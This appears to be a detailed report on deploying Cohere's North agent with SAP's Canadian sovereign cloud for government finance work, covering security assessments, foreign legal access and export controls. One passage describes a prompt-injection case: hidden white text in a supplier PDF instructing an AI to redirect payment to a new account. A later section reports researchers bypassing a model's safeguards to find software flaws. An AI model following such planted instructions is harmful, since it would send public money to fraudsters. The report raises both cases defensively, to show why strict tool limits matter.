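That caution may account for nearly all of the current score. Correct answers on this test now make up 10 percent of the index, and avoiding invented answers makes up 5 percent. If Command A+ performed as it did in May, and if the index adds up its parts by weight, the test would contribute 0.9 + 4.3 = 5.2 of the model's 6 points. Artificial Analysis has revised the questions since then, so this estimate is rough, but it still suggests that Command A+ earned very little on everything else, including the tests closest to office work, and that Cohere needs better evidence for its argument about real workloads.

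The customer gains control, speed and modest hardware requirements. Command A+ averages 3.5 minutes per task in the index, compared with 44.1 minutes for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, which costs $26.54 per task. Artificial Analysis lists the price of Command A+ as zero, but only on Cohere's own online service. In a private deployment, someone has to pay for the chips even when they are idle.

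The customer can't install the leading American models instead, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their strongest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest alternative in the table with public weights. If it is close to Kimi K3 in size, it would probably need far more hardware. A Canadian government department also may not want a Chinese model processing its accounts, even on Canadian machines.

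Command A+ may well be good enough for finding invoices and drafting payments, because S/4HANA would do most of the work that has to be exact and the model would only have to turn a request into the right query. For longer tasks, such as searching a year of contracts for signs of fraud, the customer would give up a lot by choosing Command A+. A sensible buyer would test both kinds of task on its own records before signing and compare the results with those of at least one other model in North.

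### How models reach SAP data

SAP applications usually reach language models through the generative AI hub, part of a BTP service called SAP AI Core. An application sends a prompt to the hub, which forwards it to the chosen model and returns the answer. In its 2025 plan for Cohere's models, SAP said customers would be able to test them in the hub and then use them at full scale. Some of the hub's models run on SAP's own infrastructure and others with outside providers, so a Canadian customer would need to make sure its chosen model runs in Canada.

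Permission to use a model is separate from permission to see data. An application normally signs in to the hub with its own credentials, which don't determine which invoices a particular official may open. Administrators set those permissions in S/4HANA by giving each employee roles. A clerk might be able to view one agency's invoices but not another's, and might not be able to change a supplier's bank details.

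The clerk's roles apply only if the agent logs in to S/4HANA under the clerk's identity. BTP supports this by passing the user's identity along with the request, which SAP calls principal propagation. It is easier to give the agent a technical account, a single login shared by everyone who uses the agent. However, that account needs enough rights for the most privileged user, and S/4HANA can no longer distinguish between users.

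A language model uses tools to get data from S/4HANA rather than querying it directly. It receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details it requires, and writes a short structured request to use one. Cohere Labs gives the example of a tool that looks up sales for a given day. When asked about 29 September 2023, the model names the tool and fills in the date. Ordinary software then runs the query and returns the result to the model. This is a useful safeguard because the software can refuse a request, whatever led the model to make it.

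The hub can also mask personal data by replacing a name or email address with a placeholder before the prompt reaches the model, and it can put the real value back into the answer. Masking matters most when an outside provider runs the model. It is still useful on a private machine because it keeps personal details out of the model's records. However, it can cause problems when the task depends on those details. For example, an agent can't check whether two suppliers are the same company if it only has placeholders for their names.

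North might not use the hub. If it runs its own copy of Command A+ and connects to S/4HANA through BTP's integration tools, its prompts would bypass the hub's masking, and the customer would have to rely on North's scanning for personal information. SAP and Cohere did not say in February which route they intended.

Someone also has to build the connection between North 2 and SAP. Riley lists North 2's connectors as Slack, GitHub and Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive, with financial data providers such as S&P Global to follow, but doesn't mention SAP. An SAP connector may exist even if a news story leaves it out, but a buyer should ask to see it working.

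### An illustrative request: overdue invoices

The design of the Canadian service is unpublished, so this example uses invented figures and assumes one plausible arrangement of the parts. On 1 June, an official in a federal department asks an agent to find overdue supplier invoices above C$10,000 and draft payments for them.

1. The official signs in through the department's identity system. North checks that her role allows her to use the invoice agent and its model.
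2. North sends Command A+ her request with descriptions of three tools, which search invoices, search documents and draft payments. The model asks for the invoice search and fills in the conditions: unpaid, due before 1 June, above 10,000, in Canadian dollars.
3. The connector passes this query to S/4HANA with the official's identity. S/4HANA checks her roles and searches only the records she may see. It returns three invoices, for C$48,200, C$15,750 and C$10,400. The last has a payment block because the warehouse has not confirmed delivery.
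4. The agent searches the department's payment policy. Embed and Rerank find a passage that forbids staff to pay a blocked invoice.
5. Command A+ asks for payment drafts for the first two invoices, a total of C$63,950, and tells the official why it left out the third. S/4HANA saves the drafts as proposals, so no money moves.
6. A second official, who has authority to approve payments, compares the drafts with the invoices and delivery records. He approves or rejects them in S/4HANA.
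7. North logs the request and the agent's actions. S/4HANA logs who created the drafts and who approved them.

The checks in the third and sixth steps are the most important because neither depends on the model being right. Canadian law already requires a check like the sixth. Before a department pays, the Financial Administration Act requires someone to certify that the goods or services arrived and that the price was correct, and federal policy requires a different person to authorise the payment. An agent could prepare the paperwork for both officials, but it should not replace either of them.

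Besides who signed in, the log needs to record what an auditor would need to find out why a payment went out, including the original request, the model version, the exact query, the records returned, the policy passage and the approver's name. These would be stored in at least two systems, so North and S/4HANA should attach the same reference number to each request. The log would also contain suppliers' names and amounts, so it needs the same protection as the accounts.

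### Where the request can go wrong

The official's request leaves open how to treat tax and foreign currencies. An invoice for C$9,500 comes to C$10,735 with Ontario's 13 percent sales tax, and she didn't say whether she meant the amount before or after tax. An invoice for US$8,000 is worth C$10,800 at an exchange rate of 1.35, but the query in the example would miss it because the model limited the search to invoices in Canadian dollars.

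Omissions like these are hard to catch because the approver would see two correct drafts and nothing to suggest that a third supplier was still unpaid. One good defence is to have finance staff write the query once, with the tax and currency rules built in, so that the model fills in only the date and the amount. Staff could also compare the agent's list with SAP's ordinary report of overdue invoices.

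In Cohere's own tests, Command A+ scored 65 percent on questions about files in connected storage, according to LLM Stats' *Cohere Agentic Question Answering*, and 45 percent on analysing spreadsheets, according to LLM Stats' *Cohere Data Analysis*. Another language model did the grading, and LLM Stats lists no competitor's result, so the scores are hard to compare with others. But 45 percent is low enough that a finance department should use S/4HANA for calculations instead of the model.

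The records may also be incomplete or inconsistent. Kerner cites a July VentureBeat survey in which 68 percent of companies had traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent business information within the previous six months. In the example, the warehouse may have forgotten to record a delivery, in which case the department would owe the C$10,400 that the agent left out.

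Excessive permissions can make a small mistake serious. If an agent uses a technical account that can see every agency's invoices, a clerk in one agency could unintentionally break a rule by asking about another's suppliers and getting an answer. North 2's shared agents make this more likely, since a colleague may be using an agent built by someone with much wider access. Agents also keep information from earlier sessions, so a buyer should ask what happens to it when an employee changes jobs and loses the right to see it.

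Hidden instructions are a danger because the official's request and the supplier's documents both reach the model as text. A dishonest supplier could attach a PDF with a line of white text on a white page, telling any AI system to treat the invoice as urgent and send the money to a new account. A person wouldn't see the line, but Parse might extract it with the rest of the text, and the model might act on it.

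North 2's scanning could catch this, but no detection rates have been published, so nobody outside Cohere can say how reliably. In a statement that Cohere supplied to Kerner, Jacob Rideout of the AI security company HiddenLayer said his team did not switch on agents that handle untrusted data until it "could see and control what the agents were doing".

Limits on the tools protect better than scanning because they work even when the model follows a hidden instruction. The payment tool could accept only an invoice number and take the bank account from the supplier's existing record in S/4HANA. At worst, the hidden line could then cause the wrong invoice to be sent for approval. An agent that could also edit supplier records would undo this protection, since it could change the account and then draft an ordinary payment.

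## Government security assessments and what they cover

A federal department has to decide how sensitive its invoices are before it moves them into SAP's cloud or lets an agent search them there. Canada has six levels for sensitive information, as IBM explains to its Canadian cloud customers. Three are Protected levels, which concern harm to people, organisations and the ordinary business of government, and three are classified levels, which concern the national interest, including defence and foreign relations.

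| Level | What disclosure could cause |
|---|---|
| Protected A | Injury to a person, organisation or government |
| Protected B | Serious injury to a person, organisation or government |
| Protected C | Extremely grave injury to a person, organisation or government |
| Confidential | Injury to the national interest |
| Secret | Serious injury to the national interest |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave injury to the national interest |

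The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security does not assess commercial cloud services for anything above Protected B. A department therefore can't use even a favourable assessment of SAP to justify storing more sensitive information, such as a Secret document or the name of a police informant.

### Protected B, medium integrity, medium availability

Protected B covers only confidentiality. A department also has to rate integrity (whether records stay accurate and complete) and availability (whether people can use them when needed). A leaked payroll file is a failure of confidentiality, an altered bank account number is a failure of integrity, and a pay system that is down on payday is a failure of availability. A "medium" rating means that such a failure would probably cause a medium level of injury.

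The federal profile for this combination is known as PBMM. The Government of Canada considers it suitable for taxation, public service pay, human resources and departmental finance, which is most of what a department would do with S/4HANA. The profile is a list of controls, or security measures, and it borrows heavily from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. Three of the controls matter especially for agents:

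- **Least privilege (AC-6).** Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access they need for their tasks.
- **Identification and authentication (IA-2).** The system identifies each user, or process acting for a user, uniquely.
- **Protection of audit information (AU-9).** Nobody can read, change or delete logs without authorisation.

The phrase "processes acting for users" is older than language-model agents but describes them rather well. If everyone who used North shared one technical account in S/4HANA, the department would have trouble meeting either of the first two controls.

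The provider and the department divide the work. SAP can supply the login system, but the department decides which clerk may see which invoices.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends its medium-impact profile to protect "medium-value organizational assets against non-state threat actors", according to the catalogue entry for its *Cyber security and privacy risk management*. The profile is meant to stop attackers such as criminals, so a department worried about a foreign intelligence service would need stronger protection.

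For Protected B systems that are too important for the ordinary profile, the centre has a high-value asset overlay, a set of controls that a provider adds to the Medium ones. AWS's *Support Canada’s CCCS PBHVA overlay compliance with the Landing Zone Accelerator* describes the overlay's purpose as protecting an organisation's most critical assets and keeping essential government operations running. The overlay doesn't raise the confidentiality limit, so a service that meets it is still only fit for Protected B.

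The centre now also has a Cloud High baseline for Protected B systems whose corruption or failure would cause a high level of injury. It contains every Medium control and adds stricter ones for integrity and availability, according to AWS's *Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (CCCS) Cloud High and Cloud Medium Assessments*.

### How the cyber centre assesses a cloud service

The basic procedure comes from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cloud service provider information technology security assessment process* (2018), and the centre has since given outside assessors a larger part in it. For a service that most departments will use, it now works roughly like this:

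1. The department that wants the service submits intake forms and non-disclosure agreements. The provider hands over audits it already has, such as a FedRAMP security plan, a certification report under the ISO 27001 standard, or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accountant examines how controls worked over a period of months.
2. An independent assessor, paid by the provider, tests the service and checks the evidence.
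3. The centre compares the findings with the profile. It asks, for instance, whether government data are separate from other customers' data, whether the provider's office network is separate from the cloud, and which settings the customer has to configure.
4. The provider and the department see the initial findings. The provider can explain, send more evidence or propose repairs.
5. The centre issues a final report with its findings, risk ratings and recommendations.

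Providers pay their own assessors, as companies pay their financial auditors, but the centre reviews the assessors' work. Canada's sovereign clouds depend on this programme, yet the centre currently limits its list of assessors to companies with American FedRAMP accreditation. It is working with the Standards Council of Canada on a Canadian accreditation.

The examination has broadened since 2018, when the centre left out checks on data centre buildings and staff screening. It now includes both. Google Cloud's *Protected B (Canada)* describes inspections of the company's Canadian data centres, clearances for its personnel and a review of its supply chain, as well as the technical evaluation. The 2018 process also excluded data residency, and the centre doesn't list residency among the areas it examines today.

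Even after a good report, a department must set up its own controls, test them and formally authorise the system before it can use the service. The centre's assessment covers only the fourth of nine steps in the federal process for managing cloud risk, which runs from rating the sensitivity of the data to monitoring the finished system. If the report identifies a weakness, the department can accept the risk, add a safeguard or choose another service, so two departments could reasonably reach different decisions from the same report.

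### SAP's results

SAP Sovereign Cloud Canada completed its PBMM assessment in July 2025, according to SAP. In March 2026, SAP announced that it had completed assessments against both Cloud Medium and the overlay for high-value assets. It listed five services in scope:

- S/4HANA Private Cloud Edition;
- BTP;
- SAP Analytics Cloud;
- SAP Integrated Business Planning, for supply chains;
- SAP Fieldglass, for contract workers.

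The list includes neither North nor SAP's program for managing employees, which the company had expected to add to the Canadian service in 2025. SAP wrote that other products were already available in Canada and "will be assessed in 2026", so a product being on sale doesn't mean the centre has examined it.

The results are still valuable to a department that wants agents to work on its accounts, because SAP has had both S/4HANA and BTP assessed. But SAP lists BTP, a large collection of services, as a single item. Amazon, by comparison, counted 172 individual services and features that the centre had assessed under Cloud High by 18 September 2026. A buyer should check that SAP's summary report, available through its Trust Center, names SAP AI Core, the BTP service that connects to language models.

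SAP also didn't say which version of its cloud the centre had assessed. The July 2025 assessment came before On-Site went on sale, so it almost certainly concerned the AWS version. Moving to a Bell data centre would change the building, the network and possibly some of the servers. The security terms in CanadaBuys' *Annex A* (2022), a schedule to a federal cloud contract, require each audit report to identify the services it covers. If another company hosts the data centre and has to be covered separately, the contractor must provide that company's report too. Under terms like these, SAP would need evidence about Bell's sites before it could sell the joint service for Protected B data.

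### The assessment status of North

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a Canadian assessment of North or any other Cohere service, alone or with SAP. One may still exist, because the centre gives out reports on specific vendors by email, and a department can assess a product it buys for itself without publishing the result. But companies tend to announce their assessments. Nakisa (2026), a much smaller software company in Montreal, announced in April that it had obtained authorisation for PBMM through the local route, in which a department leads the assessment and the centre checks its work. Cohere could presumably take North through the same route without waiting for SAP.

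In May 2026, Cohere announced that it had reached FedRAMP High, an American authorisation, through Second Front, a US company whose platform already had it. By inheriting Second Front's controls, Cohere got its models listed in under 90 days. North was "coming soon". The Canadian centre accepts FedRAMP documents as evidence, so some of the work may be reusable. But much of Cohere's authorisation depends on Second Front's platform, and SAP's Canadian cloud is a different environment with different operators.

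Cohere seems to be preparing for Protected B work in Canada. A job-board copy of its *Infrastructure Security Engineer (Secret + Clearance)* ad, posted in May 2026, is for a role deploying and managing Protected B environments, which is evidence of intent but little more.

Federal employees already use Cohere's software, so the missing assessment is easy to overlook. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant*, reported that the government had put Cohere's Command A model into CANChat, its in-house assistant, and would run it on "government-approved" computers in Canada. In April, Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department*, reported that up to 1,400 innovation department staff would get North itself. Neither article mentions a cyber centre assessment, and the public award notice for the second contract,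 CanadaBuys' *PR22111*, gives no security level. The innovation department presumably authorised North through its own process, and it may limit staff to less sensitive information. A finance department can learn very little from that decision about running North on Protected B payroll records in SAP's cloud.

### Adding an agent to an assessed system

The centre designed its baselines for "traditional cloud computing" and examines only the controls that are the vendor's responsibility. North would bring new risks on both the vendor's side and the customer's.

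SAP would add a model, the GPUs to run it and a connector to S/4HANA. Cohere's engineers might need access to repair North, and they are not among the SAP Canada employees who run the existing service. The assessors would also have to re-examine how the cloud separates customers. If two departments share a GPU, for example, they would need to check that no part of one department's prompt stays in memory where the other's request could access it.

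The department, as the customer, chooses which tools its agent can use. One department might let its agent read invoices, while another lets its agent change suppliers' bank details. Both could use the same S/4HANA service, with the same excellent report from the cyber centre, but the second would be taking a much greater risk.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, describes four levels of autonomy, from an assistant that offers suggestions to a system that watches for changes and acts within set limits. An agent that drafts payments for an official to approve would be at the second level, and one that makes payments itself under delegated permission would be at the third.

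The guide has two principles for agents. The first, "bounded autonomy", means strict limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions, with read-only access as the default where possible. The second, "recoverability", means people can stop the agent and repair what it did. The government wants a stop switch outside the agent and a full log in a system the agent can't alter. It also wants a human to confirm any action that spends money or updates records, unless the action is trivial to reverse and unlikely to do much harm.

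In one of the guide's case studies, a department intends to limit its agent to drafting replies to clients, but in its ticketing system, certain replies automatically mark a case as resolved. During a busy period, the agent starts closing cases, and some clients get incomplete service. A finance department could make the same mistake with S/4HANA if saving a payment proposal triggered a later step that nobody had checked. Testing the agent alone wouldn't reveal this, so the department would have to test it with its own S/4HANA workflows.

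Human approval can also become less reliable over time, because an official who has approved 200 correct drafts in a row may stop reading them closely. The guide therefore asks departments to plan for reviewer fatigue and to have experts occasionally do the agent's task by hand and compare the results.

Departments should also reassess an agent whenever its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. Connecting North to S/4HANA would change at least its tools and data sources. Even the innovation department, which already has North for searching, drafting and automating tasks, would need to reassess it before giving it access to financial records.

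### Ottawa's rules on generative AI and automated decisions

The advice on agents is guidance, mostly phrased as what departments "should" do. Other federal rules are stricter. The Government of Canada's *Generative AI in your daily work* tells employees never to enter protected, classified or personal information into public AI tools. A payroll clerk therefore can't paste salary records into the public version of ChatGPT, and needs a service the department has approved for such data. This rule creates much of the demand that SAP and Cohere hope to meet.

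The main rule on automated decisions is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government last updated in June 2025. Before putting a system into production, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. This questionnaire rates how much the system could affect people, and systems with higher ratings face stricter requirements, such as more human involvement. The department must also give notice before decisions and update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

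The directive applies only when a system fully or partly automates an administrative decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. An agent that checked benefit applications and recommended refusals would very probably fall under it, even if an official signed every letter. An agent that listed overdue invoices probably would not, although a department should get advice before it lets an agent influence which suppliers are paid. Agents outside the directive must still meet the rules on security, privacy and information management.

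All of these duties belong to the department. SAP and Cohere could help by supplying logs, test results and a description of the model, but they can't complete an impact assessment for a use that only the department knows in detail.

### Security controls and foreign legal orders

A completed assessment is good evidence that the listed services had the required controls at the time, except for the weaknesses recorded in the report. It doesn't rule out a later break-in, and it becomes less reliable as the provider changes its software, so the centre re-evaluates some services periodically.

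A government security assessment is much weaker evidence of protection against foreign court orders than of protection against intruders. Most controls in the security profile keep out unauthorized people, but a foreign court would direct its order to a company whose staff already have access. Those employees could log in with valid credentials and copy the records without any access control failing.

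Amazon and Google have both completed Protected B assessments. Amazon has also had services assessed under Cloud High, which SAP does not mention in its own results. Both companies remain under US jurisdiction after passing. The supply-chain review may treat foreign ownership as a risk, but it evidently doesn't exclude American providers.

SAP's March 2026 announcement of its security assessment results also repeats its promise about Canadian jurisdiction and claims that its sovereign cloud protects data against "foreign access risks". Readers could wrongly assume that the cyber centre had confirmed both claims. Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, prepared its *Question Period Note* (2026) for its minister the day before SAP and Cohere announced their plan. The note treats jurisdiction over data as a matter of sovereignty and lists encryption, access management and monitoring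 separately as technical safeguards. On location, it says only that departments should "prioritize" facilities in Canada, or the government's own premises abroad, for Protected B data.

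## Foreign law, export controls and who can cut off the service

A foreign government can harm a Canadian department that keeps its accounts in SAP's cloud by forcing a company to disclose the department's records or to stop serving the department. The department might not learn of a disclosure for a year, or ever, but it would notice a loss of service as soon as staff couldn't log in to pay invoices. A supplier can also stop service without government involvement, because of a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a decision to drop a product.

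Foreign court orders for data and withdrawal of the service are separate risks that need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Encryption can keep records unreadable, but it doesn't stop a provider from withdrawing the service. A second copy of the system with another provider protects against withdrawal, but it also gives foreign courts another company to send an order to.

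### Ottawa's definition of digital sovereignty

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat dealt with both risks in a November 2025 framework, *Digital Sovereignty*. The framework defines digital sovereignty as the Government of Canada's ability to "exercise autonomy over its digital infrastructure, data and intellectual property", whatever country the technology comes from. It covers only the government's own digital operations.

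Under this fairly lenient definition, a department can use German software on American chips and still have digital sovereignty, as long as it can keep operating and make its own decisions. The government considers complete sovereignty, or "digital autonomy", impossible because digital systems everywhere depend on each other.

The framework is much stricter about legal control. The government has full legal control only when it runs a service itself or uses providers that operate entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. Neither storing data in Canada nor buying from a Canadian supplier guarantees that the data is beyond the reach of foreign courts.

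None of the companies in the Canadian plan clearly passes that test. SAP Canada has a German parent, and Amazon is American. Cohere has had offices in San Francisco for years and is seeking US government business. Bell comes closest, but its parent, BCE, has owned the American internet provider Ziply Fiber since 2025. A department may still buy the service, because the framework introduces no new requirements, but the department could not truthfully claim full legal control.

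### The CLOUD Act and the test of control

The best-known foreign law for compelling disclosure is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. It builds on an older rule named after a Canadian bank, the Bank of Nova Scotia. In the 1980s, US investigators in a drug case subpoenaed the bank's Miami branch for records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade it to hand them over, but the courts held it in contempt, according to *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020).

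Microsoft persuaded an appeals court that a US warrant did not cover emails it stored in Ireland. Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court could rule on the case. The US Code now requires providers of communications or cloud computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States.

A US court therefore needs jurisdiction over the company, and the company must have or control the data, regardless of who owns them. A foreign company can come under US jurisdiction if it has directed enough of its business at the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's white paper on the act, *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019).

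Congress did not define "control", so Hemmings and colleagues looked at how courts had interpreted the term in other US rules on evidence. They found that judges consider both legal control, which is the right to direct what happens to the data (for example, by owning the company that holds them), and day-to-day control, which is handling the data in practice. Very strong evidence of one, or moderate evidence of both, can be enough to establish control.

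The cases they discuss are useful for working out SAP's position:

- A parent company almost certainly controls the data of a subsidiary that it wholly owns.
- A subsidiary doesn't automatically control its parent's data. But one court ordered a US subsidiary to produce its German parent's documents, because the two companies shared managers and the subsidiary had obtained such documents on request before.
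- A contractor can have possession of data that belong to a government. A court found that a company running a database for the state of Alaska could be made to produce it, although the state objected.
- A company that is allowed to look at a database but has never done so probably doesn't control it.

A US court with jurisdiction over SAP's German parent would probably find that the parent controlled records held by SAP Canada. Jurisdiction is quite likely in at least some cases, since SAP does a great deal of business in the United States. An order to SAP NS2, SAP's American subsidiary for government work, would be weaker. SAP NS2 is only a sister company of SAP Canada, so prosecutors would have to show that it had access to the Canadian records. Any access left over from when it managed the Canadian service would help them.

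By the same reasoning, small American shareholdings in a company such as Cohere are fairly unimportant. Hemmings and colleagues suggest that courts might borrow from US banking law, which treats holding 25 percent of the votes as control and presumes that holding less than 5 percent is not. Cohere's own business in the United States matters more.

To get the contents of an account, US authorities must convince a judge that it probably contains evidence of a specific crime. The Department of Justice advises prosecutors to approach the organisation that owns the data first, if that is practical and won't harm the investigation. A provider may tell its customer about an order unless a judge forbids it, and department policy generally limits such bans to a year. If an order conflicts with Canadian law, a US court would be expected to weigh both countries' interests, but it could still enforce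 the order.

In 2025, the Government of Canada could find no documented case of a foreign government seeking Canadian enterprises' data from their suppliers. Orders that bar suppliers from telling customers about such requests usually expire, so the lack of documented cases is reasonably good evidence that criminal investigators seldom make these requests.

It is much weaker evidence about intelligence agencies. The Government of Canada's *Data Sovereignty and Public Cloud*, a white paper from about 2018, called the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act the primary risk to data sovereignty. The act covers national security surveillance, and its special court can forbid a provider from telling a customer about an order, so Ottawa might not be notified even if every contract required it.

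### How Canadian law could widen American access

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements with other countries in which each side removes the legal barriers that would stop its companies from answering the other's orders directly. Canada and the United States began formal negotiations in 2022 but have not reached an agreement, according to Lawfare, which calls such an agreement a "critical tool" against serious crime.

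Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) recommends suspending the talks, on the grounds that US authorities could obtain Canadian data under standards that would be unconstitutional in Canada. An agreement would not by itself oblige a purely Canadian company to obey an American order, but it would remove a reason to refuse.

Policy Options (2026) raised a similar objection to Bill C-22, the proposed federal Lawful Access Act. Drawing on research by the Citizen Lab and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the article warned that the bill could give US police unprecedented access to personal data in Canada, even data held by Canadian companies. If that reading is right, a Canadian law would reduce the protection a department expects to gain by moving from Amazon to Bell.

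### Customer-held keys and a model that has to read

If only the customer holds the encryption keys, a provider can obey an order for stored data without disclosing anything readable. The CLOUD Act doesn't change this. The U.S. Department of Justice calls it "encryption neutral", meaning that it creates no new power to make companies decrypt data but doesn't stop them from helping to decrypt it. The risk therefore depends on whether the provider can decrypt the data, which is why the federal white paper called for exclusive government control of the keys to protected data in the cloud.

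The Government of Canada also noted that processing leaves a temporary unencrypted copy of the data in the cloud. A language model adds to this problem because it needs its own copy of the text.

When the agent from the overdue-invoice example handles a supplier's contract, parts of the text also end up in the search index, the prompt, the log and possibly the agent's memory. A department that encrypted only its S/4HANA database with its own keys would leave those copies accessible to a provider, so it should ask for the same protection for the index, the logs and the agent's memory.

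Encryption keys can't protect text while the model is processing it, so an operator with enough access to the machine could copy it then. An order for stored records would not normally require a company to intercept text during processing, but US authorities have other surveillance powers, and an intelligence order could stay secret.

The white paper suggested anonymising data or isolating it in hardware. Anonymising works badly when the agent needs the supplier's name. With hardware isolation, the processor keeps decrypted data in a protected area that the cloud's administrators can't read. This is a good defence against Amazon or SAP, but the customer has to trust the chipmaker. A buyer should ask whether the protection extends to the GPUs that run Cohere's models, since protecting only the CPUs would leave the prompts exposed.

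Customer-held keys do not stop a provider from withdrawing its service. A department can lock a provider out by withholding its keys, but this would also stop the department's own service. Once a provider has shut off the service, the keys are useful only if the department also has a backup of its data and somewhere to run the software.

### Both risks, layer by layer

The table applies the two risks to the parts of the Canadian service, including both possible hosts.

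| Layer | Forced disclosure | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (Nvidia, US) | Low risk, since Nvidia sells the chips and doesn't normally hold customers' data | Installed chips keep working, but US export controls could stop replacements and support |
| Data centre: Bell | Moderate to low risk. Bell houses the machines but may not be able to read the data, and its US business gives American courts a possible route | Canadian law governs the site, so a commercial dispute is likelier than a foreign order |
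| Data centre: hyperscaler | Highest exposure, since a US company controls the storage. Customer-held keys protect stored data | A US order or a company decision could stop everything above this layer within hours |
| SAP's software and German parent | The parent owns SAP Canada and may come under US jurisdiction as well as German and EU law | Software keeps running for a time, without updates |
| Cohere's model | Low risk if Cohere can't access the private installation, higher if its engineers provide remote support | Installed weights keep running, without new versions or support |
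| Operating staff | SAP Canada's staff work under Canadian law, but for a foreign-owned employer. Amazon's staff may run the machines in the AWS version | Local staff can keep the system going but can't replace the parent's developers |

A service needs every layer, so a strong layer doesn't make up for a weak one. Canadian staff can't keep S/4HANA running if Amazon has switched off the servers. Losing a hyperscaler, or a model that runs on its maker's servers, would disrupt the service immediately, while a department cut off from new chips might not notice until one broke or it needed more capacity.

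### A US order to a hyperscaler host

Suppose US prosecutors suspect a contractor of defrauding the US and Canadian governments. They want the invoices it sent to a Canadian department, which keeps them in S/4HANA on Amazon's servers in Canada.

The prosecutors would probably start by asking Ottawa. The two countries have a treaty on legal assistance and long-standing arrangements for sharing information, and bypassing an allied government would be a strange way to investigate a joint fraud. But if they got a warrant and served it on Amazon in the United States, the Canadian location of the servers would not be a defence. Amazon could argue that the warrant conflicts with Canadian law, but without a CLOUD Act agreement it would have to rely on the general principle of respect between legal systems rather than the act's special procedure.

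The result would then depend on who could use the keys. If the department alone held them, Amazon could produce only encrypted files. If SAP held them, Amazon's files would still be unreadable, and the prosecutors might turn to SAP's parent. If Amazon could use the keys itself, it would probably have to produce readable invoices. SAP hasn't said which of these would apply to a Canadian customer.

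Moving to On-Site in a Bell data centre would be a real improvement because it would take Amazon out of the case, but the prosecutors could still turn to SAP.

### SAP's parent stops the updates

The Government of Canada warns that export controls and sanctions can cut off software, updates and technical support. A German or European order to cut off Canada is hard to imagine. SAP cutting off service to comply with US rules is somewhat easier to imagine, since US export controls can cover foreign products that contain enough American technology. An ordinary commercial decision, such as dropping a small national service that loses money, is more likely than either.

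S/4HANA would keep running after the updates stopped. SAP Canada's staff could still restart servers, restore backups and manage users, and officials could still pay their invoices. Problems would build up over the following months. When a tax rate or a reporting rule changed, staff could adjust some settings but could not rewrite the program. When someone found a security flaw, they could restrict access to the affected part or switch it off, but could not properly repair it. A department could probably manage this way for weeks, but after a year it would be running its accounts on software with known security flaws.

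If SAP also ended the contract, the outcome would be much worse, because the customer rents S/4HANA as a service and might lose the right to run the software as well as the people who run it. The publicly available code in SAP's cloud layer would not help, because S/4HANA is proprietary.

Finding a replacement would be hard. Joshua van Es, a corporate lawyer, compiled a database of more than 750 online software products that Canadian organisations use. He reported in Policy Options that only 17 percent were Canadian-owned, and he found no Canadian-owned option for ERP. Moving a large organisation to a different ERP system also tends to take years.

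A department could prepare by writing three things into its contract:

- the right to keep using the installed software for a fixed period after SAP withdraws;
- regular copies of its records in a format that other programs can read;
- a deposit of the source code with an independent company, which would release it if SAP stopped supporting the product.

The first two are realistic. SAP may not agree to the third, and few Canadian engineers could maintain S/4HANA from its source code anyway.

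### A model supplier has to stop serving foreigners

The US government has already ordered an American company to cut off foreign users' access to its AI models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was for selected cybersecurity partners and had fewer safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

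Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

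Americans lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality as requests came in, so it shut both models down for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An email address or location would not have established nationality, since a Canadian can work in Chicago and an American in Toronto. Automated requests raised the same problem, because the company sending them might have foreign employees.

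The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic thought the government had overreacted and later found that several weaker models could do the same things. Most of the public detail about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back, but the order and its effects are not in doubt.

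Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed under restriction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic described those who regained access at that stage as US organisations. Meanwhile, it trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

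The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic pulled the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

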